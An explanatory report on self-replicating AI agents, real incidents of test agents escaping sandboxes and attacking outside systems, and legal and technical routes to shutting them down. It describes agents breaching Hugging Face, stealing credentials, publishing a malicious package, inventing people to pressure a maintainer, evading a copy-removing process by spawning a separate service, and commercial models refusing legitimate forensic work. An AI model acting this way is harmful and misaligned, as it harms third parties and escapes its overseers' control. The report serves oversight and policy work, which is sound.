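The small model improved without retraining when each attempt started with notes from the one before. Its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% later, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, says advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, didn't help, because the small model couldn't come up with useful questions.

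In a second experiment, Zhou and Freeman set up eight machines on Google's cloud to imitate Android devices and isolated them behind a firewall. They put an AI worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy an eight-billion-parameter model to each and get it running. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the whole process.

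This test was easier than Palisade's in one important way, because the machines had an open port that required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman therefore call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2, which directed the worm, stayed on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. The worm copied a weaker model instead, and switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread.

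Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to support its headline. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, which had orders to spread. He is right that the test shows neither a difficult break-in nor an AI deciding to replicate. But it does show an agent repeatedly doing the installation work, a serious obstacle in earlier tests, on a kind of device that seldom runs language models.

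### Fifteen television boxes and one slow model

Zhou and Freeman also bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a 26-billion-parameter model, so they split the model among all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

That is very slow for an agent. If breaking into a device took 200 queries and each answer was 500 tokens long, the 15 boxes would need about three days to generate the answers. This is consistent with the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect for a replicator on such devices, though they didn't measure it in a spreading population.

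The boxes would matter mainly because there are so many of them. According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman calculated that a botnet of two million devices, about the size of Kimwolf, could run some 133,000 copies of the model, but with a combined output equal to only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cloud customer could get that many chips by renting five eight-chip machines. A replicator would therefore still have a strong reason to get into a cloud if it needed speed, but home devices might suit it better if it needed to be hard to switch off.

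A model that fits on one cheap device is much less capable than a larger one. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with four gigabytes of memory and let it control three devices. The model tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This is only one hobbyist's test of an older model, but it suggests why Zhou and Freeman used a larger model and 15 boxes.

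Zhou and Freeman forecast that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 in their test by the end of 2026, if they kept improving at their historical rate. They called this a rough estimate. As of early December, it isn't clear whether any small model has done so.

A small model, Qwen3.6-27B, had already gone further on more suitable hardware. In May it completed Palisade's three-copy chain on machines with data-centre chips and a standard operating system. So a small model can already direct its own replication if it gets onto the kind of machine that cloud providers rent out. The forecast is about whether small models can do the same on much less convenient devices.

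### What happened when copies kept disappearing

In most of these tests, nothing removed a copy once it was running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an exception, in which agents looked after services on a computing platform while a process outside their control kept reducing the number of running copies.

One agent found that it couldn't fix the problem within the existing service because the process kept reducing the number of copies, so it created a separate service with its own copy, which the process did not affect. Another agent kept raising the number of copies in the original service, but the number fell each time, and the agent never tried to create a separate service.

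These are selected cases, so they don't show how often agents escape. But Palisade Research cites a 2025 study by other researchers in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a system for running containers.

The first agent succeeded because it could still create services after the process started removing its copies, just as a workload with a working credential can replace deleted machines. If someone had revoked the agent's permission to create services, it would have needed another identity, and the test doesn't show whether it could have found one.

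### No provider was fighting back

Agents can now break into a machine and start a copy of themselves that does the same. None of these researchers tested whether agents could keep spreading on a commercial cloud whose provider noticed and responded.

| Test | How agents got onto new machines | What tried to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Access they already had | A process that kept removing copies |
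| Palisade Research | One easy flaw planted on each machine | Nothing |
| Guan and colleagues | At least one flaw planted on each machine | Nothing |
| Zhou and Freeman | An open port that required no login | Nothing |

A real provider's countermeasures would lower the agent's chances of success, but the published success rates don't show by how much. An agent might also be easier to detect when it fails, for example if it tries the same login hundreds of times, but nobody was monitoring for such activity in these tests.

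The 2026 tests also leave out the simplest way to spread in a cloud, which is to order more machines. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that models could rent machines when this was tested as a separate task. But agents in the 2026 tests didn't have to find the money for each new machine or open another account when a provider closed the first. Quotas and identity checks should matter most at those steps.

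Providers can't count on AI companies to hold back every model that can replicate. Palisade Research reports that Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter safeguard levels. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Neither policy would apply to another company's open-weight model anyway.

A cloud company would be well placed to run the missing test, because it already has detection systems, staff who respond to alerts and plenty of machines it could isolate. It could build on the test network that Guan and colleagues plan to publish. They don't plan to publish the worm, but they are working on a way for vetted researchers to request access to it.

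## What stopped the AI agents that reached outside systems?

AI agents have already broken into other people's computers outside the laboratory, and people have had to clean up afterward. A known company or government institute was running each of the agents described here, usually in a test or a training run, so none was fully a rogue workload. Nobody has reported that any of them made a lasting copy of itself. But these incidents are the best evidence so far of how long people take to notice such an agent and what stops it.

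### ROME and the firewall alarm

Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba trained an experimental agent called ROME on cloud machines. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and signs of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an ordinary break-in or a faulty setting. When the alarms kept coming, they compared the alarm times with their training records and found that the agent had been running code at those moments. It had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted AI chips from its own training to mining, although nobody had told it to do either.

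This is the only one of these incidents in which a cloud provider's monitoring raised the alarm. But mining traffic is unusually easy to recognise, and the firewall alone couldn't show that an agent was responsible. The researchers traced the mining to the agent using training records that a provider wouldn't normally have for a customer's agent. It isn't clear how long the mining lasted or exactly what ended it.

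### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, where they could download software only from an internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store's software on July 8 and reached the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and got in partly by using credentials that its users had exposed publicly. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. They went from controlling one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

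Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials without knowing whose agents they were. According to its later reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days, and their last known action was at 14:14 UTC on July 13.

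Hugging Face didn't give the time of its first alert. It has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

The investigators had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours work that it would normally expect to take days. A provider that plans to use AI in an emergency should probably check beforehand that the model will do the work.

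OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual identity requests on its internal network. On July 20, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store. By the time the two companies shared their findings, the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for a week.

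### What OpenAI did to the model

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with some from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI shut down the research model in stages:

| Date | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Blocks the test, cuts network access and removes 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| July 23 | Reports that it has shut down all work using the research model's family and locked up the weights |
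| July 25 | Stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | Shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had found only after July 23 |

OpenAI (2026) described the research model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted". The response was thorough, but shutting down the last known version took ten days from the July 19 alert, even though OpenAI owned the model and controlled the environment it ran in. A cloud provider looking for copies of someone else's model, running under several customers' names, would probably take longer.

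OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the package store to exchange messages with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of messages, but those on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

On July 5, after agents had overloaded and crashed the store, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had used. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. The repairs had closed one route, but OpenAI kept running capable agents that had the same kind of task and the same reason to look for another route.

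The agents also left behind key material and code that other agents could use. On July 19, agents built on a different OpenAI model found these in the store's files and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents didn't have to be running for this to work, so defenders who shut down a model also have to search for the credentials and tools it left.

### Was any cloud provider involved?

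The agents used accounts at four other online services during the Hugging Face incident. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, identified one of the services as Modal, which rents out computing power. The agents took control of a Modal customer's container through an application that required no login, then used it to relay traffic and attack Hugging Face. Modal said the agents had not breached its platform or the isolation between its customers.

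That is reassuring for Modal's other customers, but it didn't stop the agents from using the container. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions a warning from Modal or any other cloud provider.

The agents also installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public page for new commands every five seconds. This resembles a botnet, with OpenAI's agents as the operator. The models that decided what to do ran on OpenAI's computers, so the program wasn't a copy of an agent. Hugging Face could therefore end the intrusion by removing the program and the stolen access, and OpenAI could have ended it by switching off the models.

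The public record may be incomplete. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar lists among the still unanswered questions whether OpenAI has identified every unauthorised action the models took.

### Four incidents that Anthropic found in its records

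OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The review began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic added a fourth in September. In all four, an outside partner had built the test, and a mistake had left it connected to the internet, although Claude was told in its instructions that it had no access.

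| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used credentials stolen from a company that ran it |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

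Nobody at Anthropic noticed these attacks while they were happening, even though each run involved 10 to 34 hours of activity. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed either. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search, and it wasn't discovered until August.

PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, had the only outside defence that worked during an attack. Its security system automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, which was quick compared with the other responses here. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, including a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 had obtained that company's credentials, which it used to get into the company's database.

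The research model stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the situation from different points, the model usually kept attacking. The other runs apparently continued until they finished. Anthropic doesn't mention any cloud provider noticing them, or any owner of the 9,000 scanned targets complaining.

An identity check delayed Mythos 5 but didn't stop it. The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the first email service it tried required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number or get money to pay for one, but it eventually found another company's email service that didn't ask for a phone number.

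Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty test setup. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

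Claude never copied itself out of Anthropic's control in the first three incidents. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that Claude had worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, and found no other case as serious.

### Nineteen actions and one alert at AISI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded fastest once an alert arrived. In late July 2026 it was comparing seven models in simulated computer networks, with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

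In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code anyway. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious examined it in an isolated environment.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised actions had started on July 25, so they may have gone unnoticed for about three days. AISI attributes the delay partly to relying on general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the tests as they ran.

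AISI could act quickly because it controlled the machines, the agents and the alarm. It also had no customers to harm by stopping all the runs, including those that had behaved as intended. A public cloud provider that received the same alert would have to consider that many people use Tor for legitimate reasons.

According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), GitHub later worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left on the site and to notify the users the agent had dealt with. The cleanup mattered because one agent had left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents had found and used. AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack its other systems.

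### The Medicare portal

In another breach, on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

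Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
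| September 11 | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours. There is no sign that anybody interrupted the agent. It had created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept any access, so it probably moved on with its research. If the agent had installed something designed to spread, the government would have had no warning for nearly three months.

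Like the Medicare case, other incidents came to light late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

### Alarms were faster than reading the records

| Incident | What alerted someone | Time before they noticed | What ended the activity | Part played by cloud and hosting companies |
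|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alarms | Unclear | Unclear | Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alarm |
| Hugging Face | Monitoring at Hugging Face; later an identity alert at OpenAI | Days at Hugging Face; 11 days at OpenAI after agents got online, despite earlier alerts | Hugging Face removed the agents' access; OpenAI later shut down the model | Agents misused a Modal customer's container |
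| Anthropic's four incidents | Reviews of test records | Up to about seven months | One model stopped itself; the other runs apparently finished | None reported, though PyPI removed a package |
| AISI | Traffic through Tor | Up to about three days | AISI ended the runs | GitHub helped clean up |
| Medicare | A review of past runs | Up to 54 days | The agent apparently finished | None reported |

Whenever somebody noticed an agent within days, it was because they saw unusual traffic or unusual use of the organisation's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had detailed records of what their agents did, often including their reasoning, but took weeks or months to find the other incidents because nobody had been looking for them. This is mildly encouraging for cloud providers, who can't read a customer's records but do see traffic and requests to the control plane. However, these organisations were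 watching their own systems and had a good idea of what was normal there, while a provider has no history of normal use for a new customer.

Most of the outside companies that helped were ones where an agent had left something in public view, such as a software package or a fake account. Apart from Alibaba Cloud, no company that rents out machines seems to have detected or stopped an agent, though some may have done so without publishing it.

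### If nobody had been running the model

OpenAI was the only developer that clearly ended an agent's continuing activity by shutting down its own model, and it did so in one of the eight incidents (counting Anthropic's four separately). Hugging Face had already removed the agents from its systems by then. AISI had similar power over the agents it was running, although the models belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. In most of the other cases, the agents seem to have stopped because their task was over.

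In every case, a known organisation was running the agent. This still mattered because the organisation could limit how long the agent ran and prevent it from starting again. It could also read the records afterwards, work out which systems the agent had entered and warn their owners, though this sometimes took months.

Defenders would have none of this help against an open-weight model with no accountable operator. Its developer couldn't restrict access to weights that strangers had already downloaded, and there would be no test whose end would stop the model. Victims would have to discover the break-in themselves, as Hugging Face did, but many wouldn't. None of the victims in the Anthropic and Medicare cases is known to have noticed before the developer contacted them.

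When Hugging Face published its first account, it didn't know whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. Its clean-up would have worked either way, because it removed the attacker's access to Hugging Face's machines. But if the agents had been running on an open-weight model with nobody in charge, they could have tried again the next day or attacked another company.

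Somebody would then have had to find the machines running the agents. Hugging Face's logs contained network names and accounts that eventually led to OpenAI. With no accountable developer, similar clues might lead to a customer account at a cloud provider, and the provider might be the only organisation able to switch the agents off.

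## Who can order a shutdown that spans several providers?

Suppose a researcher finds a rogue agent with copies at AWS, Google Cloud and a small hosting company abroad. Each company can switch off only the copies on its own machines. To stop them all at about the same time, somebody has to persuade or compel all three, and no official in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to have that job.

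### Whom would the researcher call?

She would probably start with each provider's abuse form, although AWS promises no resolution time. An AI developer might do better, because large developers rent a lot of computing and are likely to know people at the provider. Without such a contact, a warning can go unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach did for almost 36 hours.

In the United States, the FBI can ask a provider to act but generally needs a court's approval to force it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives to federal agencies, but not to private cloud companies.

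A provider that believed an outsider who asked for a shutdown could act under its own contract, even if the paying customer objected. AWS, for example, can suspend an account immediately over a security risk. Deciding whom to believe is harder. If the customer pays the bill, has harmed nobody and says the software is theirs, the provider has only the outsider's claim to justify a shutdown.

### What courts can order

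A judge can direct several companies with one court order. Microsoft has sought such orders against botnets through civil lawsuits since 2010. It sues the unknown operators as "John Does" and asks for a temporary restraining order before they learn of the case. The judge can then direct hosting companies and domain registries to disable listed servers and domain names. The restraining order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and a longer-term order requires a hearing. The company requesting the restraining order normally has to post a bond, which can compensate anyone the order wrongly harms.

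Another company could use the same method against a rogue workload, but only if the workload had harmed that company. The company would also need to list the servers, and the list could be out of date by the time a judge signed the order.

Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has also allowed a US judge to issue a single warrant for remote access to computers in five or more federal court districts, if those computers have been damaged without authorization. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used such warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 US computers. The FBI did this by triggering PlugX's own self-delete command, which a rogue workload might not have. The rule also fits hacked computers much better than rented ones, because renting a computer doesn't damage it.

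Investigators can seize domain names with a warrant too. The registry for .com is in Virginia, so a US court can authorize the seizure of a .com name even if its owner lives abroad. This helps only if the workload depends on a domain name.

All these tools require a legal wrong, and it isn't certain that an AI agent can commit one. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect criminal investigations of the summer's AI attacks to face an extremely high burden. The agents acted autonomously, and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to break into other networks. Investigators could have the same difficulty getting warrants. They don't need a named suspect, but they do need a crime, and US computer crimes generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. No court seems to have decided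 how this requirement applies to an agent with no operator.

### Emergency powers

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models within weeks of their release. The Commerce Department placed export controls on the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

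A similar order could cut off an API-dependent replicator if the government knew which model it was using, but not a weight-carrying one.

The president has broader powers, but they fit this problem poorly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block transactions in response to a foreign threat, but a workload with no owner may not count as foreign. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him close communications facilities during a war or threat of war, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

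British ministers can make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an emergency threatens serious damage. These regulations could probably apply to a cloud company's British data centres. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, but this power doesn't cover companies that rent out machines.

| Tool | What it requires | Could it reach a workload that has broken no law? |
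|---|---|---|
| The provider's own contract | Grounds in the contract, or notice | Yes, but only at that provider |
| Civil court order | A likely legal wrong and urgent harm | No |
| Warrant for remote access | Evidence of a computer crime | No |
| Domain seizure | Evidence of a crime involving the domain | No |
| Export controls | A technology the government may control | Yes, through the company that hosts the model |
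| Emergency powers | A sufficiently grave threat | In principle |

If a workload's account was opened with false details, investigators may be able to pursue a fraud case. But if a willing customer rents the machines under a real name, and the copies pay their bills and attack nobody, there may be no offence. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law would even let software control a limited liability company with no human members. Such a company could rent machines in its own name. Without an offence, contracts would be the only practical way to stop the workload, and each provider it used would have to decide separately whether to act.

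### Is anyone responsible for a rogue AI?

No law or international agreement appears to assign responsibility for stopping a rogue AI or paying for the damage. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found that legal liability was unclear even for the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, where everyone knew which company had run the agents. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts think existing US law may not cover rogue agents.

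Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that a developer might be like a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

Holding the owner responsible makes sense when there is one. It would give AI companies a reason to secure their tests, and providers might become less tolerant of customers who knowingly run such agents. But if someone started the workload under a false name using an open-weight model, its victims might have nobody to sue. A lawsuit would also come too late to stop the copies.

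### How providers warn one another

US privacy law generally lets a provider warn its competitors by sharing a customer's account records, but not the contents of the customer's files. The provider can give either to the government without a court order if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. A rogue workload that was only spreading might not meet that standard.

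Providers mostly share technical clues, such as hostile network addresses, through personal contacts and industry groups. A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they do this, but it lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities specific to advanced AI. The agreement is voluntary and doesn't appear to commit any member to shutting anything down.

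Several laws now require companies to tell the authorities about serious incidents:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
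| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre companies, among others | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Adopted in 2022 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Companies running the largest models | 15 days | Bill in committee |

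The EU's voluntary code comes closest to covering a rogue workload. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and explicitly includes cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. NIS2 covers cloud companies, but it concerns incidents that seriously disrupt services or cause considerable damage. A provider might therefore have no duty to tell anyone about a rogue workload that pays its bills and disrupts nothing.

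Even the shortest of these deadlines is long for a workload that can copy itself in an hour. The reports could still help investigators connect copies that different companies found, if the agency receiving them passed on the details.

The state laws might not last. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the federal rules.

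### A simulated National Security Council

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the research organisation RAND ran to test how US officials might respond if rogue AI agents had already spread widely. Players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. In the first half, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world.

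Players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these choices as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

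Players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and isolate data centres that might be compromised, which made sense whoever was responsible. A cloud provider can likewise isolate an infected account, because it can cut off a program's network connection without knowing who wrote the program.

In all four exercises, players wanted to shut down specific systems instead of everything, and doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to coordinate with the companies that ran them. They also wanted a detailed plan in place before a crisis.

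The exercises show what informed people would ask for, but not whether it would work. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places, although seven went to current or former senior officials. Smith and colleagues also chose an extreme scenario. In a milder one, with a few dozen copies and no deaths, senior officials might not be paying attention.

### Cutting the power

If a provider refused to act, the government might consider cutting its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. The paper suggests that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

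Colgan and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses: monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, disconnecting its network, and finally cutting it off from the grid. Each step can fail for its own reasons. Blocking every network path, for example, requires reaching many private companies. Even cutting off grid power might not work, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

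The main scenario is a moderately dangerous agent on identifiable hardware. A mid-sized firm has adapted a licensed model and runs it as an agent on rented capacity. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the agent. A data-centre operator could still switch off the machines, but if it refused, getting a court order would take time.

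Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down an agent is unlikely to help if it can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A self-propagating workload is designed, or has learned, to do this.

### What remains if ordinary measures fail

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens catastrophe. It covers only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. This excludes local steps such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer expects to be an important part of any overall response.

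One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings would weaken the effect, and a windowless one with metal siding would cut the field strength tenfold. The pulses could also wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

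Another option is to shut down the internet. If the largest network companies all stopped announcing routes, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of those companies are outside the United States. The US government might more easily disable the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, since nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the country. But stored copies of the records would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Vermeer thinks either approach might be feasible for a time, but a capable AI could get around it.

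He considers physically disconnecting the whole internet infeasible, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it already occupied, and people would have to remove it without using the internet.

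Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other software. One type would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down the AI's copies and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunting program could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI had to steal capacity, but the limits that kept the hunting program under human control might leave it too weak to win. The program that uses up computing power would also be self-propagating, and Vermeer treats an off switch as optional because the rogue AI might exploit it.

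He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should focus on prevention and on planning with others beforehand. This is a strong argument for cloud providers to act while a workload still has few copies and ordinary measures can reach them.

### Arranging a shutdown in advance

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

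The bill would help with few rogue workloads. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and it covers an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The small open-weight models that have already copied themselves in tests would almost certainly fall below those limits. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It doesn't appear to require cloud providers to stop a customer's rogue agent.

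*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes preparing much more of the infrastructure. Governments would track AI chips, inspect data centres and be able to switch chips off. Some of this needs no new technology, but Barnett and colleagues rate chips that can report their own location as far from ready. Their proposal would also limit the release of dangerous open-weight models.

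Without waiting for a law, providers could each name a contact who is on duty at all hours and agree beforehand on what evidence they would accept from one another. When one found a rogue workload, they could all isolate the suspected machines at the same time. A judge or independent reviewer could then decide what should happen next, so no provider would have to delete anything on another company's word.

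Whoever can order a shutdown across several providers can remove a customer from much of the internet. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. A government could have a critic's software shut down by calling it "rogue", and large providers could use a joint blocklist against a competitor. Players in two of the RAND exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into many products. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would significantly expand government authority, but argue that waiting until dangerous AI is in use would require much more intrusive measures.

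A mistaken shutdown would also do more damage if several providers carried it out together. When Google took Railway and UniSuper offline, Railway still had machines at other companies, and UniSuper still had a backup elsewhere. A joint shutdown could take away that protection, which is a good reason to limit it to actions that providers can quickly reverse and to leave backups alone.

Foreign providers may refuse. A US judge can't easily compel a hosting company with no US business, and a formal request to another government can take months. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep 24-hour contact points, but mainly to preserve evidence and help investigations. China and Russia haven't joined. For this reason, the players in RAND's exercises wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI in place before a crisis. If a foreign host wouldn't cooperate, network companies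 elsewhere could still null-route its addresses, though this would also block traffic to its innocent customers.

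## How would each measure fare against an AI agent that adapts?
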